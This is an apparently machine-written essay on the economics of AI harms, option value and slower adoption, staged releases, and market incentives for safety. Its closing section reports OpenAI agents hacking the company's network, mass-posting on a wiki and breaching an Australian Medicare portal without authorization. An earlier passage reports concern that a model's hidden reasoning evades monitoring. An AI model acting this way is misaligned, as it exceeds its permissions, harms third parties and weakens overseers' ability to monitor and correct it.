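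Both results can be true, since an average over all workers can hide a fall among new entrants, and Denmark may differ from the United States. Other causes, such as a slump in technology hiring after the pandemic, may explain part of the American decline, although the researchers tried to adjust for conditions at each firm. Neither study extends into 2026, so neither captures the effects of the more capable AI agents that companies have adopted since.

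If the American finding is right, much of the harm consists of jobs that employers never offered. Nobody can say which graduates would have been hired, so there is no list of people to retrain or compensate. Even when someone is dismissed, the cause can be hard to identify, because the employer may have used models from several developers while also cutting costs for other reasons. The link between a model and a loss is a little clearer in creative work. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) points out that illustrators and writers may lose income to models trained on their own work. But each model learned from millions of people's work, and an illustrator's lost commission could be due to any of several competing products.

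### Lost skill

People who rely on a tool may get worse at working without it. The clearest measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before they introduced such a system and the three months after.

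Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent). Afterwards, when working without AI, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent). The rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. If the decline was real and exposure to AI caused it, doctors missed adenomas in about six more patients out of every hundred. The 19 doctors in the study were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

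The study can't prove that AI was the cause, because the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to be exposed to it. Patients in the later period may have been less likely to have adenomas, although the result held after adjustment for factors such as age and sex. The clinics also performed many more colonoscopies after introducing AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Three months is a short time to lose a skill acquired over thousands of procedures. It may be more plausible that doctors had become less attentive because they expected the screen to alert them. Inattention would be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge.

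The study did not test whether detection recovered. A hospital could afford to schedule regular sessions without AI or pay for refresher training, but nobody yet knows how much practice recovery would take. Until that is known, a hospital that withdraws a faulty system may provide worse care than it did before buying it. The problem is more serious for trainees who have always worked with AI, because they have no earlier skill to recover.

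A hospital knows which product it bought, but it is hard to prove that the product led to a particular patient's cancer. The doctor might have missed the growth anyway, and the AI was off during the examination. The hospital also decided how often doctors would practise without the AI.

### Text that nobody can sort

Machine-written text now makes up a large share of what people publish online, but estimates depend heavily on what researchers count. For *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), the marketing company Graphite ran an AI detector on 65,000 English-language articles from a public web archive. The share classified as mostly AI-written rose quickly after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 and levelled off at about half during 2024. Ahrefs, which makes search-marketing software, found at least some AI text on 74 percent of 900,000 new web pages from April 2025, but only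 2.5 percent appeared to be entirely AI-written.

Neither figure measures how much machine-written text people read, and Graphite found that human-written articles still dominated Google's search results. But machine-written text does damage even when it is true and useful, because readers and researchers can no longer assume that a fluent article reflects someone's knowledge or effort, and have to spend more time checking.

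Filtering doesn't solve this, because even a good detector makes many mistakes in a large collection. In Graphite's tests, its detector wrongly flagged 4.2 percent of articles from before ChatGPT as AI-written and correctly identified 99.4 percent of articles that Graphite had generated with GPT-4o. At those rates, in an archive of 900 human articles and 100 AI-written ones, the detector would catch about 99 of the AI-written articles but also flag about 38 of the human ones, so more than a quarter of what it removed would be human work. The detector would do worse on text that a person had edited or that came from an unfamiliar model.

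Developers could instead watermark their models' text with a hidden statistical pattern. But light rewriting can weaken the pattern, people running open-weight models can leave it out, and nobody can add it to text already online.

AI developers also have a stake in this problem, because they train new models on web text. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) found that models became steadily worse when each generation learned mainly from the output of the last. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that keeping the original human data and adding machine-written text to it avoided the collapse. Funding can therefore pay to preserve archives of older human writing and to have people produce and verify new material. It can't restore the web as it was in 2021, and nobody could fairly assign the cost to one company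 when thousands of publishers used dozens of models.

The table ranks these harms by how far money can repair them and how easily someone can trace them to one company, with 1 as the highest rank. The rankings are judgements, particularly for lost skill, because nobody has measured how well people recover it.

| Harm | How far money can repair it | How traceable it is to one company |
|---|---|---|
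| Intimate images | 1. Platforms remove most reported copies, but private ones remain | 1. Clear when a hosted tool posts the image, much less so with open-weight models |
| Lost work | 2. Retraining recovers part of the lost earnings, and payments can replace more | 4. The employer is usually known, but the AI developer's share of the blame is not |
| Lost skill | 3. Practice may restore it, except in people who never had it | 3. The product is known, but its effect on a particular patient is hard to prove |
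| Changed information supply | 4. Archives preserve older text, but nobody can reliably sort the rest | 5. Many publishers and models contribute |
| Death | 5. No repair is possible | 2. Chat records can identify the product, though its role may be disputed |

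## Does irreversibility justify slower adoption?

If AI is hard to withdraw and some of its damage is hard to repair, that seems to be a reason to adopt it slowly and see what happens, to be weighed against the drawbacks of delay. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s, at first for forests and wild land.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when a government should allow development of a natural area. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a plan to run a ring road around Paris through public forests. A government can put off such a road and still build it later, but it can't bring back the old forest once the road is built. If the government expects to learn more about what the forest is worth, waiting lets it use that knowledge. Economists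 call the value of keeping the choice open "option value". Henry proved that a planner who ignores option value, by using only the average estimate of each future benefit, will make irreversible decisions too often, even if the planner doesn't mind risk.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, estimate the value of keeping a choice open, using a partly invented example. A wild relative of corn grows in a remote part of Mexico, and breeders might use it to create a crop that regrows every year. They assumed that developing the land would bring expected future benefits of $3.1 billion, compared with $0.8 billion for preserving it. But the plant might turn out to be worth more than the development, and a government that had waited could still choose to keep it. That possibility was worth $328 million. Because development is irreversible, the government should develop at once only if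 the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than $328 million.

The OECD notes that option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. It adds that a policy's costs can also be irreversible, as when a fishing company has bought boats that have no other use. The effects of delay can be irreversible too. A hospital that waits five years to adopt a good diagnostic system cannot go back and treat the patients who needed it in the meantime. The forum post *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments* makes the related point that an opportunity may disappear while people wait.

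The argument for waiting also depends on where new knowledge comes from. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) contrasted an oil company, which must drill some wells to find out whether there is oil under the seabed, with biologists, who can study a forest's medicinal plants without anyone cutting the forest down. If only development produces the information, the case for some early development is stronger. Fisher and Hanemann thought that knowledge about environmental damage usually came from separate research, but they called this an empirical question. Economists who write about AI now disagree on the same point.

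### If time reveals the harm

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy with many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have very harmful uses. If those harms emerge, some sectors will be unable to switch back. Their example is secondary schools that can't get rid of chatbots even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. In this model, society discovers the harm at the same rate however many sectors have adopted the technology, so it can learn by waiting.

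In their numerical example, the new technology has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the technology are then stuck with it. Every quiet year is mildly good news. A dangerous technology has a 37 percent chance of getting through 20 years without a disaster, while a safe one always does. After 20 quiet years, the probability of danger has therefore fallen to

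0.2 × 0.37 / (0.2 × 0.37 + 0.8) ≈ 8 percent.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a sector should adopt a new technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back after a disaster. Sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should adopt first. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new one improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 when it improves by 3.8 percent. Faster improvement slows adoption partly because they assume that damage grows with capability, and partly because a few years' delay matters less when large gains are still to come. If the damage in a sector is smaller than what the technology produces there, faster improvement speeds up adoption instead, although adoption should still be gradual.

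These timetables depend heavily on how good the new technology is at the start. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that it begins only as good as the old one, so early adopters gain almost nothing. In the 2.6 percent case, their equations imply that no sector should adopt it for about 18 years. If it began 20 percent better than the old one, the safest sectors should start adopting it after about three years, though the most dangerous should still wait about 35. The model is therefore a better guide to the order in which sectors should adopt AI than to the dates.

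One of their proposed policies needs only a rough version of that order. A regulator could let sectors with low potential damage use the technology freely and keep it out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date. Judging roughly where AI could do the most damage is easier than judging the probability of a disaster.

### If only use reveals the harm

Gans (2024) assumes the opposite, that society learns about harm only by using AI and that more use makes discovery more likely. The paper, *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, is a draft of an article published the following year.

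The model has two periods. Using AI everywhere for one period brings a benefit b, which is 1 in this example. If AI is harmful, it also does damage d = 3, for a net loss of 2. The probability that it is harmful is µ = 0.3, and a benefit in the second period counts for δ = 0.9 of the same benefit in the first. Society chooses the share of the economy, x, that adopts AI in the first period. If AI is harmful, society finds out with probability x, so only adopting it everywhere is sure to show whether it is harmful.

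Suppose first that society can reverse adoption. Full adoption has an expected value of b − µd = 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 in the first period. If AI turns out to be harmful, society stops using it and gets nothing in the second period. If AI is safe, which has a probability of 0.7, society carries on and gains 1. The total is

b − µd + δ(1 − µ)b = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.73.

Partial adoption is worth less than full adoption. If society adopts nothing in the first period, it learns nothing, adopts AI everywhere in the second and gets 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Raising x from 0 to 1 adds 0.1 in immediate benefit, plus δµ(d − b) = 0.54 because society can then avoid a second-period loss of 2 if AI is harmful. The value of any plan is therefore 0.09 + 0.64x, which is highest at x = 1.

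Now suppose that whoever adopts AI in the first period must keep it. Society may still discover the harm, but it can protect only the part of the economy that has not yet adopted. The probability of discovering harm is 0.3x, and the loss that then continues is 2x. After discounting, this costs 0.9 × 0.3x × 2x = 0.54x², so the value of the plan is

0.09 + 0.64x − 0.54x².

This is highest where one more unit of adoption adds nothing, which means 0.64 − 1.08x = 0. In general terms, the best rate is

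x = 1/2 + (b − µd) / (2δµ(d − b)) = 0.5 + 0.1/1.08 ≈ 59 percent.

At that rate the plan is worth about 0.28, so the ability to undo adoption is worth 0.73 − 0.28 = 0.45, almost half of what safe AI would produce in a full period. Society could spend up to that amount in advance, for instance on keeping older systems working, and still be better off.

Learning can justify adoption that would otherwise look like a bad bet. If the probability of harm is 40 percent, using AI for one period has an expected value of −0.2, and a society that could learn nothing would stay away. If adoption is reversible, however, using AI everywhere for a period and then deciding is worth −0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.34. Such a trial pays as long as µ is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb), or 49 percent with these numbers. If adoption is irreversible, even the best partial trial stops paying at about 37 percent. (Gans's draft prints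 a minus sign in that denominator and a different expression for the 59 percent rate, but both formulas here follow from its own equations.)

Gans also adds Acemoglu and Lensman's kind of learning to his model and calls it lab learning. The table compares the two kinds of learning, using the original 30 percent probability of harm and a laboratory test that catches half of all harmful systems. Each cell gives the best rate of first-period adoption and the value of the plan.

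| How society learns about harm | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| It learns nothing | 100%, worth 0.19 | 100%, worth 0.19 |
| Through use | 100%, worth 0.73 | 59%, worth 0.28 |
| Through a laboratory test | 100%, worth 0.46 | 0%, worth 0.36 |

Irreversibility makes it worthwhile to delay adoption completely only when society can learn whether an AI system is harmful without adopting it, such as by testing it. The test only has to catch more than about 35 percent of harmful systems for waiting to be worth more than the best irreversible trial.

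### Which kind of learning fits AI?

Gans expects laboratory results to carry over well for products that behave the same way outside the laboratory, such as drugs or building materials. He is more doubtful about systems whose effects depend on how people respond to them. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but change behaviour once millions of people use it.

Some harms from AI can be found by testing before launch, while others appear only through use. xAI could have learned what Grok would do to a photograph of a woman by trying it before launch. Laboratory tests of the colonoscopy software would not have revealed that Polish doctors' detection rates would later fall when they worked without it, because the decline took months of clinical practice to develop. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use may help society learn, but they leave the study of such experiments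 to future research.

Even wide use may reveal less about harm than Gans assumes. In his model, full adoption always exposes the harm by the end of the first period. But millions of people have used chatbots for years, and economists still disagree about whether chatbots have reduced employment among young workers. If full adoption had only a 50 percent chance of exposing the harm, the reversible plan would be worth 0.46 instead of 0.73. Being able to undo adoption would be worth 0.24 instead of 0.45, because society would often fail to notice the harm.

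Both models also leave out risk aversion, which matters when the possible damage is extreme. In Gans's reversible case, immediate full adoption is still the best plan, worth 0.89, even with a 1 percent chance of damage 100 times as large as the benefit. Many people would refuse that bet, with good reason if most of the damage happened before anyone could react.

### Damage that continues after use stops

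Gans's reversible case assumes that damage ends when society stops using AI. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) distinguishes a loss that nobody can restore from a decision that closes off future choices. xAI could withdraw Grok's image feature, but it could not recall the copies of images people had saved.

In the worked example, full adoption is worth much less if damage lasts after society withdraws the system. If half of the first period's damage continues through the second, the expected loss from that lasting damage is 0.9 × 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.405, so full adoption is worth 0.325 instead of 0.73. If 90 percent of the damage continued, full adoption would be worth almost nothing. To show that it is safe to launch first and learn later, a company would therefore have to show that someone could repair most of the damage, as well as that it can shut its model down overnight.

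Spending on mitigation can make faster adoption reasonable. If it cut the damage d from 3 to 2, the value of the best reversible plan, before counting the cost of mitigation, would rise from 0.73 to 1.03. The value of the best irreversible plan would rise more, from 0.28 to 0.76, and the best rate of first-period adoption would go from 59 to 100 percent. Mitigation is worth more when adoption is irreversible because the damage lasts longer. Gans points out that mitigation can also reduce the need to learn by using AI, since there is less harm to discover and avoid.

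However, if society adopted AI everywhere because it expected a repair programme that nobody then funded, the irreversible plan would be worth only 0.19, and it would have been better to stop at 59 percent adoption. A promise to pay for repair later is a weak reason to adopt quickly unless somebody has set the money aside or a court can enforce the promise.

### Testing on a limited number of people

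A government can allow a limited release of an AI system before deciding whether to approve a wider one. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a decision in two stages. If a system's expected benefits exceed its expected harm to everyone, the regulator allows immediate release. Otherwise, the regulator allows only a beta test with a restricted number of users, then uses the results to approve a wider release or order a withdrawal. The regulator makes both decisions because developers ignore much of the harm to other people and may be too optimistic about the risks.

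The right size for the test depends on how quickly information accumulates, and a smaller first step makes sense when a small trial is informative. Guerreiro and colleagues assume diminishing returns, so the first thousand users reveal more than the next thousand. Suppose a million users would reveal the harm for certain, and the chance of learning rises with the square root of the number of users. A test with 250,000 people then has a 50 percent chance of revealing it, and a test with 10,000 has a 10 percent chance. If learning followed the same square-root rule in Gans's irreversible example, the best rate of adoption would fall from 59 to 41 percent, and the plan's value would rise from 0.28 to 0.34.

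Regulators already use this approach elsewhere. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced "regulatory sandboxes" in 2015, in which firms test financial products on a limited number of customers, and more than 50 regulators have since done the same. For AI, Guerreiro and colleagues point to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. In June, in an announcement titled *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic decided for itself how to run each stage of this release, whereas under the economists' proposal a regulator would have decided whether the first stage had gone well enough.

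A limited test may still hurt people who never agreed to take part. If xAI had offered Grok's image feature to only 10,000 users, those users could still have altered photographs of anyone. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring testers to use only photographs of people who had consented, though it would then learn less about how the public would misuse the tool.

Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that a regulator can fully withdraw an algorithm after the test, so that it does no harm in the second period. They represent irreversible release by giving the second period no weight. Testing then has no value, and the regulator approves systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and bans the rest. This is too extreme for most hosted AI. In Gans's model, an irreversible first step is still useful because society can use what it learns to protect everyone who has not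 yet adopted the technology. The extreme case is more accurate for an open-weight model, so a regulator would have to run the test before the developer published the weights.

### Preparing to regulate later

Governments may not know enough to decide how fast AI should be adopted or how large a test should be. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should prepare to regulate AI while avoiding heavy regulation in the near term. They want governments to require reports from leading developers, protect employees who disclose risks, share information with allies and build the capacity to test models before release. They also want legal definitions that regulators can update quickly and better protection of model weights against theft.

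Winter and Bullock's reasoning resembles the argument for saving the forest. Governments will probably need to govern powerful AI eventually, but they don't yet know how, and new institutions take years to build. If they start only when the danger is obvious, they may be too late, but if they write detailed rules now, they may get stuck with bad ones. Winter and Bullock say their measures would put only negligible burdens on AI companies, with taxpayers bearing most of the cost. That is plausible for whistleblower protection and information sharing, but less so for mandatory testing before release, which they also include, because a test that takes months delays the product.

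They go further and suggest that, given the stakes, almost anything that slightly improves the chances of a good outcome is worth its cost. A finance ministry can't use that standard to choose between proposals. They also treat knowledge and legal authority as enough to keep options open. A regulator can have excellent information about a model and still be unable to recall copies of it, or switch off a system that hospitals can no longer work without.

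In the worked example, raising the chance that full adoption exposes harm from 50 to 100 percent adds 0.27 to the value of the plan if adoption is reversible, but only about 0.06 if it is irreversible. Protecting weights from theft helps keep it possible to withdraw a hosted model. But to get most of the benefit from better information, governments would also have to ensure that important users of AI kept a working alternative, and somebody would have to pay for it before anyone knew whether it would be needed.

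## Do market incentives lead firms to prevent and repair harm?

Companies already pay for some safety work voluntarily, because accidents can drive customers away. The private return on that work is what the company gains, while the social return also includes what everyone else gains. A filter that stopped Grok from editing photos to undress strangers would have protected women who had never paid xAI anything, so much of its social return would have gone to people outside the company. A company that considers only its private return will turn down safety work that costs more than the company would gain, even when the social return is far greater than the cost.

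### Why safety pays companies too little

Bengio and colleagues call the externality from fake intimate images a typical market failure. They add that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread over many people, appear late or are hard to trace.

The effects of these obstacles multiply. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that anyone traces a harm to the company that caused it, a 40 percent chance that a claim then succeeds, and a successful claim covers half of the loss. The company can expect to pay for 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10 percent of the harm. If that share comes to $8 million but is not due for ten years, a company that discounts future costs at 10 percent a year will value it at $3.1 million today.

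Safety research can also benefit competitors. If a developer spends $10 million on a better way to detect dangerous requests and publishes it, that developer and four competitors might save $4 million each. The method is worth $20 million to the industry but only $4 million to the developer that paid for it. Keeping it secret wouldn't help the developer much, since it would still save only $4 million and the others would have to repeat the work or go without.

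Testing takes time as well as money. Suppose two developers are about to launch similar products, and a three-month test would cost each of them $5 million but save each $15 million in later claims and lost customers. If both test, each ends up $10 million better off than if neither does. But a developer that launches while its rival is still testing takes $40 million of profit from the rival. Launching without testing is then more profitable whatever the rival does. If the rival tests, launching brings in $40 million instead of $10 million, and if the rival launches, it avoids a $30 million loss. So both launch without testing, although they would each earn more under a rule that made them test first.

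Bengio and colleagues warn that developers face this kind of pressure, and that governments competing over AI may face it too. Even so, 12 companies voluntarily published or updated documents in 2025 describing how they would manage the risks of more capable models, though there is little evidence yet of how well such commitments hold up over time. Critics say that competition has already weakened some safeguards. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, safety researchers objected that the model could solve hard problems without writing out its reasoning, which they read for signs of misbehaviour. Marcus (2026), in *Pause OpenAI, now*, quotes one commentator's accusation that OpenAI had given up this safeguard "to stay competitive". The accusation is an opinion about OpenAI's motives, and Marcus, a longstanding critic of the company, shares the commentator's distrust.

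### Why repair pays even less

Suppose an AI system has caused damage that will cost outsiders another $80 million unless someone repairs it, and the repair costs $30 million. Society would gain $50 million from the repair. If the company responsible expects to bear 10 percent of the continuing loss, however, the repair saves it only $8 million, so it does nothing. It will pay for the repair only if the share it expects to bear is greater than

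30 / 80 = 37.5 percent.

Prevention is more likely than repair to pay for itself. Suppose the same damage had already cost outsiders $120 million, for a total of $200 million, and spending $30 million before launch would have prevented all of it. The company would have saved its 10 percent share, or $20 million. If the accident also drove away customers worth $15 million in profit, prevention would have saved $35 million, more than it cost. After the accident, those customers have left and the company owes its share of the first $120 million whether or not it repairs anything, so repair can save it only its $8 million share of the remaining $80 million.

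One advantage of repair over prevention is that the company knows the harm is real. If the accident had only a 50 percent chance of happening, prevention would be worth $17.5 million to the company in advance, so it would not spend $30 million on it. A company can therefore reasonably decide against prevention, have the accident, and then find that repair isn't profitable either. Voluntary pledges may still fund some repairs, but a company that can't afford to pay claims has even less reason to act.

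Dividing responsibility among several developers weakens the incentive further. Suppose courts make developers pay for the whole $80 million but split it equally. A single developer would save $80 million by making the repair. With two developers, each would save $40 million, so either would be willing to pay for the $30 million repair alone, but each would prefer that the other did. With three, each would save $26.7 million, and with four, $20 million, so none would pay for it alone.

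The developers could solve this by sharing the cost of repair. Four of them could contribute $7.5 million each and save $20 million each, but they would have to agree on how much of the damage each had caused, and the damage would continue while they argued. The problem is smaller when each developer can repair its own part. For example, X can delete the images Grok posted there without anyone else's help. Nobody can sort the web's machine-written text by developer, so a developer that paid to clean it up would mostly be repairing other companies' damage.

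### How competition can increase safety spending

Competition can also push companies to spend more on safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one developer that sells access to a language model to several competing deployers. The example is a group of travel agencies with AI chatbots. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses business or pays a penalty, so it has a reason to make the chatbot safer. The companies make their decisions in four stages:

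1. The developer decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each deployer bargains separately with the developer over the fee for using it.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety training to add with its own data.
4. The deployers decide how much to produce and compete for customers.

At each stage the companies anticipate what will happen later. A deployer's cost of producing one unit, including accidents, is

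c = a + b / (k + n<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>β</sup>.

Here n is the amount of data the developer uses for safety training and k is the amount the deployer adds. The exponent ρ is less than 1 because the developer's general data suits each deployer's work less well than the deployer's own data. The accident cost that training can reduce is b, and a covers all other costs. If β is 1, as in the examples below, doubling the total safety training (k + n<sup>ρ</sup>) halves the accident cost that training can reduce.

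If the developer has not already done enough, each deployer adds training until the total reaches

(βbA / λ)<sup>1/(1+β)</sup>,

where λ is the price of the deployer's training data and A measures how much its profit grows when its costs fall. Competition matters through A. A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. Take five deployers whose products are moderately similar, with a score of 0.5 on a scale from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. In Tsoy's equations, for every $7 that one deployer gains by cutting its costs, the other four lose $4 between them. A single owner of all five would count only the net gain of $3. Independent deployers each count the full $7, so they choose 53 percent more safety training than would maximise the industry's combined profit.

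The result isn't necessarily good for everyone else. The table uses Tsoy's formulas to compare three possible targets for safety training with what five competing deployers choose. The last row assumes that deployers bear 10 percent of the harm from accidents and that safety training can reduce all of it.

| Target | Moderately similar products (0.5) | Very similar products (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest industry profit | 153% of target | 191% of target |
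| Highest combined benefit to industry and customers, leaving out harm from accidents | 97% | 109% |
| Highest combined benefit, counting all harm from accidents | 34% | 37% |

Competition leads these deployers to provide close to the amount of training that is best for the market, but when most of the harm falls on people outside the market, this is only about a third of the amount that would be best overall. Tsoy's own extension covers harm to consumers, but the same calculation applies to outsiders. If training can't prevent some of the harm, the best amount overall is lower, because cheaper AI products sell more and each extra sale causes some of that harm.

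More competitors don't always mean safer products. With a similarity score of 0.5, going from two deployers to five reduces the safety training behind each product by 17 percent, because each deployer sells less and so gains less from making each sale safer.

### Why the developer may do too little

In Tsoy's main model, the developer pays nothing when a deployer's product causes an accident. The developer still has a reason to improve safety, because deployers will pay more for a safer model. The same safety training serves every deployer, so the developer gains more from it when there are more deployers. With enough deployers, the developer may do all the safety training itself.

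But the developer pays for training before it negotiates fees, and the fees give it only part of the benefit. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and the developer gets half of each deployer's gain through a fixed fee. As long as the deployers still do some training of their own, the developer uses only a quarter of the safety data that would maximise industry profit. If it charges by the amount of use, it uses only 18 percent in the five-deployer example. A usage charge makes every sale more expensive and drives some customers to rivals, so each dollar the developer collects costs a deployer about $1.17, and the two sides settle on a lower fee.

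The deployers would be better off if they all paid the developer to do more safety work. But each negotiates alone and has no reason to pay for training that also helps its rivals. When the developer does all the safety work, however, it may do more than is best for industry profit if it has strong bargaining power and the deployers compete fiercely.

Extra safety training by the developer doesn't necessarily make products safer, because deployers can respond by doing less of their own. Suppose each deployer wants its product to have a total of 100 units of safety training. When ρ is 0.5, the number of units the developer provides is the square root of its number of training examples, so 2,500 examples provide 50 units and each deployer adds the other 50. If the developer uses 6,400 examples instead, it provides 80 units and each deployer adds only 20. The deployers save money, but their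 products are no safer. Safety improves only if the developer provides more than 100 units, such as 120 units from 14,400 examples.

### What regulation does in Tsoy's model

A minimum standard for the developer works the same way. In the example above, requiring 6,400 examples would leave the products as safe as before, though it could raise industry profit by moving work to the developer, which can do it once for everybody. A standard of 14,400 would make the products safer. If the standard is too strict, the developer may leave the market.

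A regulator can instead set a minimum for the finished product. This changes nothing if deployers already meet it. A higher minimum forces them to add training or get more of it from the developer, and Tsoy finds that the developer never responds by doing less. But deployers pay more, and may stop using AI if the standard is too demanding. Tsoy contrasts these results with an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, in which weak safety regulation could reduce safety. That model had one developer and only one deployer, so deployers did not compete.

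A fine that quadruples the cost of the accidents that training can prevent leads deployers to double their total safety training. A subsidy that pays half of their training costs raises the total by 41 percent. Subsidizing the developer instead helps mainly when deployers have stopped training for themselves, since deployers who still train may respond by doing less. Fines reduce profits and so may slow adoption, while subsidies need public money. Tsoy suggests taxing the companies to fund part of a subsidy to the developer, because the whole industry benefits from the developer's training.

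If a regulator moves part of the deployers' existing liability to the developer, the developer raises its fees to match, and neither safety nor profit changes. Adding new liability increases safety if training can prevent most accidents. If it can't, the extra cost may shrink the market enough to reduce safety spending.

In Tsoy's model, competition between developers lowers their fees but doesn't change how much they spend on safety. The option of switching to an open-weight model has the same effect. But deployers that do switch generally end up with less total safety training, because no developer is paid to provide extra training for all of them.

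### What the model leaves out

Tsoy models common, fairly small accidents that become rarer with more training, and excludes catastrophes. The model assumes that deployers are all alike, that AI gives none of them a large enough advantage to drive out the others, and that regulators enforce every rule perfectly. Harm to outsiders affects a company's decisions only when it costs the company money, such as through fines or lost business. No company gains by launching early, so we can't tell from the model whether a race to launch would outweigh the benefits of competition.

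The model also covers only spending on prevention. A travel agency that makes its chatbot safer can win customers from other agencies, but it is harder to see how compensating someone who received bad advice last year would do the same. Tsoy's result is therefore a reason to expect firms to prevent more of the accidents that customers notice, but it is little evidence about repair.

### What customers reward

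Experiments and surveys give some evidence that customers reward safety when they are the ones at risk. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 participants to make decisions about things like investments and gifts. Some first talked to an ordinary chatbot, and others to a more flattering version that tended to tell them what they wanted to hear. Participants found the more flattering version less useful and less enjoyable. They were also less willing to use it again, although the evidence for this was weaker.

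The researchers then tested 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more flattery over time. This is evidence that companies don't have to keep increasing flattery to attract users, but it doesn't show that the market will remove it. The ordinary chatbot already gave 63 percent more arguments for the participant's initial view than against it, and customers may like roughly that amount of flattery. The short decisions in the experiment also differ from the months of companionship that led some users to campaign for GPT-4o's return.

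Loss of privacy is another harm that customers will pay to avoid. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) asked 1,999 American users of AI assistants to choose between hypothetical plans with different prices and privacy terms. Their choices implied that they would pay $11.20 a month to stop people from reading their conversations. If a million customers paid that much, the company would earn $134 million a year, enough to justify a substantial privacy programme. But every feature in the plans affected only the subscriber, so the survey didn't measure whether users would pay to protect strangers.

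A good reputation doesn't always win a large market share. Of the people who ranked both ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, 59 percent trusted Claude more. Yet 58 percent of all users relied mainly on ChatGPT, and only 7 percent on Claude. Trust in Claude was much higher among its users than among people who had only heard of it. Zou concludes that newer companies earn trust through use, though people who already trusted Claude may also have been more likely to try it. If Zou is right, spending more on safety may not attract many new customers, because customers can't judge the result until they switch. Users also acted on their privacy concerns mainly when they knew how a company handled their data. They are even less likely to know how a company treats people who don't use its products.

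### What investors notice

Investors could push companies towards safety if they expected harm to reduce profits. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) used 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 to measure news about four kinds of AI risk: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. It then tested whether shares that reacted more strongly to each kind of news earned different returns.

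Only misinformation had a reliable effect. After adjustment for other common influences on returns, the shares that did best during unexpected increases in news about misinformation earned about half a percentage point more per month than those that did worst. Policy events such as the passage of the EU's AI Act caused the main peaks in this news, so Shen thinks investors were responding to clearer regulation. The lack of a reliable effect for the other three risks doesn't prove that investors ignore them. Investors who own shares in many companies can spread the risk of an accident at any one of them, so they may not demand a higher return for bearing it.

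A company's share price may still fall after an accident. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) found that shares in five American financial companies lost an average of 21 percent relative to expected returns in the short term after AI incidents. A loss that large would give a board reason to invest in prevention. With only five companies, though, one bad case could account for much of the average, and the companies may have had other problems at the same time.

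Investors also need to find out about the harm. The consultancy Oxford Economics argues that companies' public filings describe AI risks in generic language that reveals little about how often incidents happen or how serious they are. If so, a company can cut its safety spending without investors noticing until something goes wrong.

### What exposure changed at OpenAI

In 2026 a series of incidents at OpenAI showed how a company can change its behaviour after outsiders discover a problem. The incidents involved AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In August, after agents had hacked the company's own network, OpenAI said it was increasing monitoring and improving its safeguards (Satter, 2026, *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI*). Outside researchers then found that agents had made roughly 17,000 posts on a little-used German wiki. The day after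 the researchers published their findings, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*).

*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) described the first reports under that framework, which covered six more incidents, on 17 September. But OpenAI had been slow to warn some of the people affected. Its agents broke into an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and Australian officials heard about it almost three months later. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI apologised on 29 September, the week after the prime minister made the breach public.

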